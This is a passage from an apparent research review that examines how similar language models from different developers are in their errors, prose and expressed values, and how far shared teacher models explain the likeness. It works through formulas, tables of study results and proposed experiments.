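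A more serious problem is that each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. If half the questions resolve to yes and two people each independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, their errors will correlate at 0.75, although their forecasts are unrelated. Two perfect forecasters who both give a coin toss 50 per cent will have identical errors without having made a mistake. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on different questions.

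The direction of the errors is more informative, since all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Three unrelated biases would all be in the same direction one time in four, so this isn't conclusive either. Much of the error was probably avoidable, because the Metaculus community had an average squared error of 0.084 and the best model 0.161, although people could follow the news while a question was open. Before ChatGPT existed, the community's biases across five topics resembled the models' (a correlation of 0.87). This hints that the models picked up their biases from human writing, but five topics is a very small sample.

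### Similar prose and shared mistakes

Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 70 models and reports 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The researchers converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers to the same request by two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The pairing of DeepSeek-V3 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max was at the top of that range. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

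As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Those answers mostly respond to different requests, however, and any two descriptions of an iPhone case will have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter baseline of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of their similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

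Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and a river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers. Time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics. A river is a good metaphor, so this repetition isn't a shared mistake. Similar prose can also hide factual differences, as when two almost identical paragraphs give different years for the same battle and only one is correct. Models may also give the same wrong year in paragraphs that have nothing else in common.

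Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether similar prose goes with shared mistakes. They collected answers from 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, to the same 100 open-ended requests. The models then took ten benchmarks with definite answers, answering each question five times. For every pair of models, the researchers matched each of one model's answers with each of the other's, which gives up to 25 pairings per question, and calculated

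$$W = \frac{\text{pairings with the same wrong answer}}{\text{pairings with at least one wrong answer}}.$$

If the two models are wrong at overall rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the value to expect by chance is

$$W_0 = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 + p_2 - p_1 p_2}\,h,$$

where $h$ is how often wrong answers by the other 36 models match on the same question. The chance-corrected score is $(W - W_0)/(1 - W_0)$. For example, suppose two models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, and other models' wrong answers match half the time. The fraction is $0.04/0.36 = 0.11$, so $W_0$ is 0.056. If the observed $W$ is 0.20, the score is 0.15.

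The factor $h$ corrects for tempting wrong answers, but it may hide mistakes that most of the 38 models share. The rest of the formula uses overall error rates, so it doesn't correct for how hard each question is.

To compare the models' prose, Tieman and Markou used embeddings and also a distance based on file compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so a second text takes up less extra space if it follows the patterns of the first. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$ and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the distance is

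$$D(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

Two texts that compress to 600 and 500 bytes separately and 900 together have a distance of $400/600 = 0.67$. If they shared no patterns, they would take 1,100 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

Part of this distance reflects only which characters the texts use and how often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again, and removed the part of each original distance that could be predicted from the scrambled texts. The remaining distance depends on features that involve order, such as recurring phrases and sentence structure.

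Among pairs of models with similar accuracy, difference in meaning had no detectable relation to shared failure. The partial rank correlation, which compares how two measures order the pairs when other factors are held fixed, was −0.019 (95 per cent interval −0.108 to 0.070). Pairs further apart by compression distance tended to share fewer failures. That correlation was −0.148, or −0.216 (−0.309 to −0.122) when difference in meaning was also held fixed, and the latter was negative on all ten benchmarks. The average score for shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 in the closest group of pairs by compression distance to 0.086 in the most distant. When the researchers grouped pairs by difference in meaning instead, it fell only from 0.141 to 0.139.

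Two models that phrase things differently are somewhat less likely to fail together, even if what they write means much the same. The relation is weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the pairs' ranks. It also depends on how the data are analysed. Without the correction for scrambled text, greater compression distance went with slightly more shared failure (+0.101). The estimate of −0.148 shrank to −0.026 when the researchers adjusted for accuracy with a straight line instead of ranks. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models that are far apart makes a group more reliable.

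## How alike the expressed values of different models are

An answer key can show that two models share a factual error, such as the same wrong year for a battle, but there is no answer key for whether a woman should lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. If both models advise against it, they may share good judgement or a bias, or they may just be giving the advice almost anyone would give. Correcting for chance doesn't settle this, since people don't answer moral questions at random. A better baseline is how often people agree with one another on the same questions.

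Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts from models and people on 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91.2 per cent of the time on average, and the human annotators did so 88.1 per cent of the time. Since people agreed almost as often without a common teacher, the models' agreement does not by itself show that they had one.

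The models' reasons were more alike than people's. Anyone who judged an everyday action wrong could select any of ten principles to explain why, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping. The researchers measured the overlap within each pair by dividing the number of principles both had selected by the number at least one had selected. It averaged 0.69 between the three models and 0.42 between people. The stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts.

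The models also tended to depart from human opinion on the same scenarios. Each matched the majority human verdict about 89 per cent of the time. If their departures were independent, two models would agree on about 80 per cent of scenarios, rather than the observed 91. Some of the excess probably comes from close cases, since each majority rests on only three annotators and a different three might have sided with the models.

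### Self-report, choice and conduct

Studies of models' values measure at least three things. One is self-report, which is how a model answers a questionnaire about its priorities. Many researchers use the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who described ten basic human values, including security, power, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people, and respondents rate how much each one is like them. Other studies measure choice, which is the option a model picks when a dilemma sets one value against another.

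Conduct is what a model does when a user wants something done. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a user who missed their late father asked for a letter in his voice. Three Claude models expressed sympathy but declined to write as the father, unlike most of the other models. A questionnaire about benevolence would be unlikely to predict this difference.

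The values that models report are a poor guide even to the choices they make in dilemmas. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models both Schwartz's questionnaire and a large set of dilemmas, and the results correlated at only 0.32 on average. The correlation was also low, at 0.41, for 47 people who took both tests.

Models even seem to share some of this inconsistency. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with written responses to concrete conflicts in ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the conflicts than in the questionnaire, and nine gave power and conformity lower priority. Averaged across all ten values, 7.8 models shifted in the more common direction,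 compared with the 6.2 expected if each shift were random. However, GPT-4o wrote the questions and scored the answers, so its own tendencies may have contributed to the pattern.

### Near-identical profiles

The most striking evidence of convergence comes from VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 four-option questions that Huang and colleagues built from 3,000 Reddit posts seeking advice. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the possible actions for each post, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers then measured how often each of five American and five Chinese models chose the action for each value. The resulting ten-number profiles correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, whereas correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

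Two models whose value profiles have a correlation of 0.99 may make the same choice in far fewer than 99 per cent of dilemmas. Suppose two dilemmas each offer one action that favours security and one that favours benevolence. If model A chooses security in the first and benevolence in the second, and model B does the reverse, their profiles are identical even though they disagree on both dilemmas.

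Models seem to differ on individual decisions. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models with a human vote on 100 dilemmas, and the models matched the vote 62 to 88 per cent of the time. If the lowest and highest scores came from the same version of the prompts, those two models decided at least 26 of the dilemmas differently.

Sample size also explains part of the contrast with people. Each person in VALACT-15K answered about 107 dilemmas, so they saw an action tied to any given value about 43 times. If someone chooses that value a quarter of the time, chance alone will typically move the measured share by about seven percentage points. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, so chance moves their shares by less than one point. Noise lowers the correlations between people, but it probably couldn't produce a correlation of −0.79 by itself.

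The average profile of the models correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the 47 people. Averaging cancels individual quirks, so two random halves of a large crowd will have almost the same average profile. A language model has learned from text by millions of people and may well give something close to their average answer. Two models that do so will have matching profiles whether or not they share a teacher. A pair of models should therefore be compared with a pair of large groups of people, not a pair of individuals.

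The wording of the options also matters. An action written to express power can easily sound domineering, while one written to express benevolence usually sounds like good advice. The similarity between the ten models may partly reflect a shared ability to recognise good advice.

The values that models express remain somewhat alike when the models write their own answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues ranked the ten values by how strongly two models expressed them in value conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 put security first and universalism second, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max put universalism first and benevolence second. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.87. But when the researchers instructed the models to live by one particular value, that value rose to first place in every case, even if the models normally ranked it last. Two companies could therefore use system prompts alone to make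 nearly identical models express quite different priorities.

Similarities between models are easiest to see where people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge whether someone behaved acceptably. They asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human ones and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. The models' shares were close to the human shares when nearly everyone agreed. When people split almost evenly, the GPT models' shares were off by about 34 percentage points on average, often because the models gave the same verdict nearly every time.

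When Russo and colleagues pooled ten models from six families, the gap on these contested dilemmas shrank only to about 30 points. Pooling should have restored the split in human opinion if different models reflected different parts of it. The models' explanations also drew on fewer values, with the ten most common making up 81.6 per cent of all mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models were mostly repeating the community's most common reasons and leaving out its rarer ones.

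### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Another way to compare models is to make each one choose between many pairs of outcomes and then work out how much it appears to value each outcome. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The method assumes that a model attaches a score $\theta_i$ to outcome $i$ and picks it over outcome $j$ when

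$$\theta_i + \epsilon_i > \theta_j + \epsilon_j,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ are random noise. Fitting the scores, or utilities, to thousands of choices gives each model a list of numbers. For two models with utilities $u_i$ and $v_i$, the similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}},$$

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

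Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, expressed more similar values, including across model families. Most models also expressed similar views on 150 proposals for American policy, and leaned left. *Utility Engineering* hypothesizes that overlapping pretraining data causes this similarity, but didn't test it.

Part of the increase may come from the measurement. The weaker models chose less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more noise, which lowers the measured correlation between models. Suppose the true correlation between two models' utilities is 0.8 at every level of capability. If half of the variation in each weak model's utilities is noise, the measured correlation will be 0.4. If only a twentieth of the variation in each strong model's utilities is noise, it will be 0.76. Measured similarity would then almost double with capability, even though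 only the consistency of the answers had changed.

Critics have mostly objected to forcing models to choose. *Utility Engineering* had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which required a preference, GPT-4o's answers again ranked the countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Other models often give neutral answers too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two values mattered equally or that it depended, and they did so in 48 to 100 per cent of cases when stating their preferences.

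A defender of forced choices can reply that a truly indifferent model would pick each side equally often, so its fitted utilities would be equal. GPT-4o consistently favoured some countries when it had to choose, even though it called all the lives equal when it was allowed to. So two models with similar utilities may share real priorities, or they may only break ties in the same way. Shared tie-breaking also matters to someone who asks several models to pick one of two answers, but it isn't a shared moral outlook.

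A single ranking may also be too simple to describe a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that the inconsistencies in models' choices didn't look like random noise around one ranking, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. If a model switches between several rankings, a single list of utilities blends them, so two models could have similar lists but differ in when they switch.

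The utilities also don't reliably carry over to conduct. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models that predicted about 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard had a much larger effect, with a win rate of 76.8 per cent.

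*Utility Engineering* found that models' utilities carry over to their behaviour to some extent in simpler cases. Asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. But this is still a choice between outcomes, which is very different from how well a model does its work. Similar utilities are therefore decent evidence that two models will make similar choices, but only weak evidence that the rest of their behaviour will be similar.

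### Differences between developers

The clearest evidence that models differ in the values they express comes from how they answer requests. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues took more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI, answered more than 300,000 such requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value.

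At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so this count can be high even if any given pair rarely disagrees. If each pair had only a 2 per cent chance of disagreeing, independently of the others, at least one pair would disagree on about 74 per cent of requests, which is close to the observed share. The true rate per pair must be higher, since one model with an unusual answer can differ from all eleven others at once. The more than 70,000 requests on which most of the models diverged substantially are better evidence of disagreement.

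Many of the differences were between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. But Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also found more than 26,000 requests to which OpenAI's own five models responded very differently, although OpenAI trains them all to follow the same published rules.

OpenAI's rules leave room for interpretation. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed whether 5,000 answers complied with them, and each pair of models agreed between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce agreement a little over 50 per cent of the time.

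These results are compatible with the near-identical profiles from VALACT-15K, because two models can rank ten broad values in the same order and still differ on whether to write a dead father's letter. The requests were designed to produce conflict, and many contained a strong opinion that pushed the model toward one side. The results therefore show that models from different companies can diverge, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

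Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a different method and also found differences between companies' models. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short descriptions, such as a student copying from a classmate during an exam. The behaviour in each description violates one of six moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) or merely breaks a social norm. The ratings of models from the same company tended to cluster, most clearly for OpenAI. Compared with a sample of American adults, models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently.

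Kirgis also reports that these differences grow with capability, but the growing distance is between models and people, not necessarily among the models. Larger models from nearly every company moved in the same direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. This trend is therefore compatible with the convergence in *Utility Engineering*, even though the two papers seem to conflict. Kirgis cautions that his results are preliminary, because he had few questions and only one human sample.

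A much larger comparison has a similar ambiguity. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in one space, with a dimension for each of Schwartz's values. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Maps of the results show the models in tight clusters at the edge of the human population, and the researchers conclude that models converge on a narrow core of values.

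The researchers' own distances suggest more variety than that. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.54 from the average human and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 away, so the two models must be at least 0.97 apart, nearly twice the reported average distance of 0.53 between people. The maps reduce ten dimensions to two with a technique that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so they can make such gaps look small. Nine of the twelve leading commercial models in the comparison were closest to the same type of human respondent, a type drawn to novelty, power and independence. Six of those nine came from OpenAI.

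Zhang, Chen and colleagues also compared base models with the assistants built from them. Assistant training made each model's answers more consistent, but it moved different families in different directions, so the models didn't all end up with the same profile. Qwen moved almost straight towards the human average, while earlier Llama models moved well off that line. Successive versions from one company also had different profiles.

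### One dilemma on which two models agree

In one VALACT-15K dilemma, the separated parents of a three-year-old boy had agreed to talk before introducing him to a new partner. The father now denies they made the agreement and plans to take the boy to his girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The mother can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family values they both promised to uphold. Suppose an American model and a Chinese model both recommend the meeting.

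A shared teacher would explain this agreement. If both companies fine-tuned on answers from a model that often suggests calm conversations, both students could have picked up the habit, as students do in training experiments. Shared human norms would explain it equally well, since advice columns and family counsellors have recommended talking things over for decades, and both models were trained on such advice. Similar company policies would also explain it, since neither company wants its product to take sides between parents, and graders at both may have rewarded answers that bring people together. If each explanation makes the agreement 90 per cent likely, observing it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

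Asking a few hundred people the same question would be a start. If nine in ten also chose the meeting, human norms would be enough to explain the models' agreement, though they might not be the actual cause. If people split evenly between the meeting and insisting on being consulted, while the models consistently chose the meeting, norms alone would be a poor explanation.

Company policies take effect mainly in assistant training, so the next step would be to test the base models. If they already favoured the meeting, policy would not be needed to explain the preference. The test would work best with older base models, because newer ones may have been pretrained on a good deal of text by other models.

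A researcher could separate the effect of the teacher from that of the policy by training copies of one base model under the same written policy but with two teachers that disagree about the dilemma. The training would use only requests unrelated to families. If the copies then disagreed about the dilemma in the same way as their teachers, the policy couldn't be the reason. Repeating the experiment with one teacher and two policies would show how much the policy can affect the copies' answers.

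Without access to the models' training, the researcher could look for a quirk they share with the suspected teacher. Suppose the teacher recommends a meeting when the child is six or younger and a written agreement when the child is seven or older. People don't switch at that age, and companies are unlikely to have a policy about it. If both models also switched at seven, a common source such as that teacher would be by far the most likely explanation.

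## How much of the likeness comes from shared teachers

Models from different developers share more mistakes than chance would produce, but shared teachers may not be the reason. Many developers draw on a few teachers, and students pick up their teachers' habits. Developers also have much else in common, though, and any of it could make two models alike even if no model had ever trained another.

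| Rival cause | What it predicts that a shared teacher does not |
|---|---|
| Overlapping web text | Base models that never trained on another model's text already share mistakes, and people make many of the same ones |
| The same public fine-tuning data | The likeness fades when developers switch to different datasets, even if the same teacher wrote both |
| Similar guidelines for rating answers | The likeness appears on sensitive or contested requests but hardly at all in arithmetic |
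| Similar architecture | A model with an unusual design makes different mistakes even if it has the same teacher |
| Rising accuracy | Equally accurate pairs overlap equally, with or without a common teacher |
| Converging internal representations | Capable models grow alike even if they trained on unrelated data |
| Hard or faulty questions | The overlap shrinks once researchers correct the answer key and compare equally hard questions |

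If a shared teacher makes its students' errors more alike, the extra overlap should fall on questions that the teacher gets wrong, and the students should tend to choose the teacher's wrong answer.

### Likeness that base models already have

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which base model had written a passage. It was right 85 per cent of the time with six public models from different families, against 17 per cent for guessing. With three models of different sizes that they had trained on the same web pages, it was right 56 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. The classifier closed about 82 per cent of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy in the first case and a third of it in the second. Training on the same text can evidently make models much harder to tell apart even when no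 teacher model wrote any of it, although the six public models also differed in other ways.

Training text also affects what a model is good at. Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, trained very small models on either the 1911 Encyclopaedia Britannica or a mixture that included dialogue and speech to children. Some models learned from the text alone, while others also learned to match the probabilities of larger "teacher" models trained on the same text. With 10 million words of training text, models trained on the mixture were better at recognising grammatical sentences than those trained on the encyclopaedia, by an average of 7.6 points with teachers and 7.9 points without. These overall scores don't show which items each model missed. Still, two developers who train on similar text could end up with models that have similar strengths and weaknesses,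 even without a common teacher.

In *Shared Imagination* (2024), models often agreed on answers to questions about invented concepts. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about a concept it had made up and marked one option as correct, and other models then tried to pick that option. When the first model had written a paragraph about the concept beforehand, the others chose the marked option 86 per cent of the time without seeing the paragraph, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the assistant versions, so assistant training isn't needed for the effect. Most models from before ChatGPT scored at or barely above chance.

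*Shared Imagination* suggests that the pretraining text is responsible for the likeness. The timing would fit if later base models had been trained on a lot of chatbot text from the web, which would make the chatbots unintended teachers. But the older models also did poorly on ordinary multiple-choice tests, so they may simply have lacked the skill.

Base models also share some of their most common metaphors. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 complete metaphors after an opening that imitates an assistant ("Sure! Happy to help."). All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen most often compared it to a thief.

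Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples. Adding one example of the image the model already preferred for a topic raised that image's share to between 48 and 92 per cent. The model did not learn a food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, from one example, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. However, five to seven copies of the food metaphor for time were enough to teach it. A teacher with a strong habit may repeat it in thousands of answers, so I expect teachers can introduce new likeness as well as amplify existing likeness.

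These base models don't reflect human text alone, however. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's old davinci-002 as relatively free of model-written text, because newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on other models' outputs. Olmo 3's base model did, since Qwen rewrote part of its training data. Comparing models with people avoids this problem, and the biases that Spiro found in human forecasts from before ChatGPT hint that human text is a source of the likeness.

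### What assistant training adds

If teachers matter mainly in fine-tuning, models should be more alike in their assistant versions than in their base versions. The paper that introduced CAPA, the chance-corrected measure of shared mistakes, compared five pairs of models of similar size. One of the models was Falcon Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text it has read. The others are transformers, the usual design, which can look back at every earlier token.

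| Pair | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, assistant versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon3 and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon3 (same developer) | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |

Every pair became more alike, and the similarity between Falcon3 and Llama rose fourfold. Shared teachers would explain this, but so would similar rating guidelines or the same public fine-tuning data. These other two causes are hard to separate from shared teachers, because chatbots wrote many of the public datasets and do some of the rating. Part of the rise may come from CAPA's sensitivity to confidence, since assistant versions are usually more confident than base versions.

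Among the assistants in the table, Falcon3 was closer to other developers' transformers than to its own developer's Mamba model, which suggests that architecture matters. Among the base models, though, Falcon3 was closer to the Mamba model. One unusual model like Mamba can't settle the question, particularly as its training may also have differed in other ways. The leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used don't settle it either, because models there with the same base architecture probably often share copied weights.

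Assistant training narrows some models' answers more than others. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers from each model to each of 200 questions. All ten answers had the same meaning on 28.5 per cent of the questions for the assistant version of Qwen3-14B, 5.5 per cent for a small Llama assistant and 1 per cent for a Mistral one. The Mistral figure was no higher than that for Qwen's base model. If similar guidelines were pushing all models towards one approved answer, the narrowing should be more even. But the experiment measures variety within each model, and two models that each give varied answers could still favour the same ones.

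Commercial models also remain easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier identified which of five chatbots had written an answer 97.1 per cent of the time. After Llama and Gemma base models were fine-tuned on the same dialogues from a single teacher, ChatGPT, a classifier in the same paper could tell them apart only 59.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50. The commercial chatbots are far less alike than that, at least in style.

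A classifier trained on other models' answers, but not Grok's, attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Grok may have been trained on ChatGPT's text, directly or through the web, or it may only be that ChatGPT's style is the least distinctive among the models the classifier was trained on.

Models' answers resemble one another more in meaning than in form. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared answers from 18 models. On a scale of distance in meaning, answers from two different models to the same prompt were 0.18 apart, less than twice the distance between two answers from one model (0.10). Answers from two different models differed in length by 1,511 characters on average, about three times the difference between two answers from one model. Student models tend to copy the length of their teacher's answers, as Alpaca did, so these differences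 in length also count against a single dominant teacher.

### Accuracy and faulty questions

Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more wrong answers even when they come from different developers. Shared teachers could still be a cause, because a good teacher raises its students' accuracy and may also pass on its remaining mistakes. If several developers' models became accurate this way, their accuracy partly reflects the teacher's influence, and a regression that controls for accuracy will attribute some of the teacher's effect to accuracy.

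Faulty questions are a simpler cause of shared errors. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 test questions, 160 of which every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of these, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous error is therefore more often a sign of a faulty question than of a bad teacher. Such cases are rare, however, and every pair of models shared more wrong answers than random choice would produce.

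Models also seem to favour some wrong options regardless of the question. On one problem, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and it still favoured that answer when Bradley removed the question and showed only the options. Such a preference could come from a teacher or from ordinary text in which the option's wording is common.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) concludes that the difficulty of a case only partly explains why systems fail together. Even on cases that two dermatologists had both got wrong, automated systems failed together more than independent systems would. The paper adds that what is difficult for a model may depend on its training data.

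### Whether internal representations converge

A representation is the list of numbers a model computes internally for an input such as a word or an image. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if the models differ in architecture, training data or type of input. If so, two capable models would become similar even without a shared teacher or shared training text.

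One common test uses nearest neighbours. For an input $x$, let $N_A(x)$ be the $k$ inputs whose representations are closest to it in model A, and $N_B(x)$ the same for model B. The score is the average over inputs of

$$\frac{|N_A(x)\cap N_B(x)|}{k}.$$

A nearest-neighbour measure gives "otter" a score of 0.7 if seven of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that the link between similarity and performance appears only with this kind of measure.

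Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the score from shuffled data, convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures relations and distances separately, both among near neighbours and across the whole set of inputs.

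Whether convergence explains shared mistakes depends on what the models converge on. If they converged on reality, they would make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones would have no particular reason to match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. A language model's observations are largely what people write, including their misconceptions, so this reading does predict shared mistakes. However, that makes it hard to distinguish from the effect of overlapping web text.

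Two models can agree about neighbours and still give different answers. Both may place Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne close together, while one gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives Sydney.

### Studies that relate lineage to likeness

None of the large surveys of shared errors, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tieman and Markou, recorded which models were trained on which others' outputs. Lee and colleagues estimated how heavily several models had been distilled, but didn't check whether the more heavily distilled models make the same mistakes.

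*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data or a base model makes systems' outcomes more alike, but doesn't fully explain the likeness. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) found that using the recorded parentage of 2,934 models to predict their benchmark results raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Models resembled their parents more in specialised knowledge and complex reasoning than in the ability to follow instructions. However, these parents are models that developers modified or merged, rather than teachers, and a benchmark score doesn't show which questions a model missed.

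Bradley grouped the 37 models by their shared wrong answers. Anthropic's models fell together, as did most of Meta's Llama models, showing that a model's family affects the mistakes it makes. The assistant version of Llama 3 70B was an exception, unlike every other model in the comparison.

The lineage maps by Adhikesaven and colleagues could supply what the surveys lack, a record of which models share a teacher. A researcher could then compare pairs of models that have a recorded common teacher with pairs that don't. Undisclosed teachers would make the effect look too small. Suppose, for illustration, that overlap is 0.30 for pairs with a common teacher and 0.20 for pairs without. If half of the pairs with no recorded common teacher actually have one, their average overlap will be 0.25, and the measured effect will be 0.05 instead of 0.10.

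*ErrOPD* (2026) follows a planted error from teacher to student. Its teachers sometimes cut a list short after the seventh item. The student learned by matching the teacher's probabilities on text the student had written. After 42 training steps with a teacher that made the error 48 per cent of the time, the student made it 25 per cent of the time. With a teacher that had an error rate of 78 per cent, the student's rate was 63 per cent, though most of its output no longer had a readable format.

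In another version, the teacher sometimes replaced the seventh item's identifier with a made-up string. The student learned to write something other than the real identifier at that point, but it did not learn the teacher's string. Two students of such a teacher would give different wrong answers on the same item. This would count as likeness under error consistency, but not under agreement when both are wrong. A longer training run might have taught the student the string as well.

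### An experiment that would isolate the teacher

The cleanest test starts with two base models from different developers, A and B, and two teachers, 1 and 2. Both teachers answer the same requests. The researcher fine-tunes one copy of each base model on each teacher's answers, which gives four students, and measures the overlap in their mistakes on questions that were not in the training data. All the numbers that follow are invented. Before fine-tuning, A and B have an overlap of 0.20. Afterwards, the overlaps are:

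| | B with teacher 1 | B with teacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A with teacher 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| A with teacher 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Pairs with the same teacher average 0.34, and pairs with different teachers average 0.27. If $O(A_1,B_2)$ is the overlap between A taught by teacher 1 and B taught by teacher 2, the effect of sharing a teacher is

$$\frac{O(A_1,B_1)+O(A_2,B_2)}{2}-\frac{O(A_1,B_2)+O(A_2,B_1)}{2}=0.34-0.27=0.07.$$

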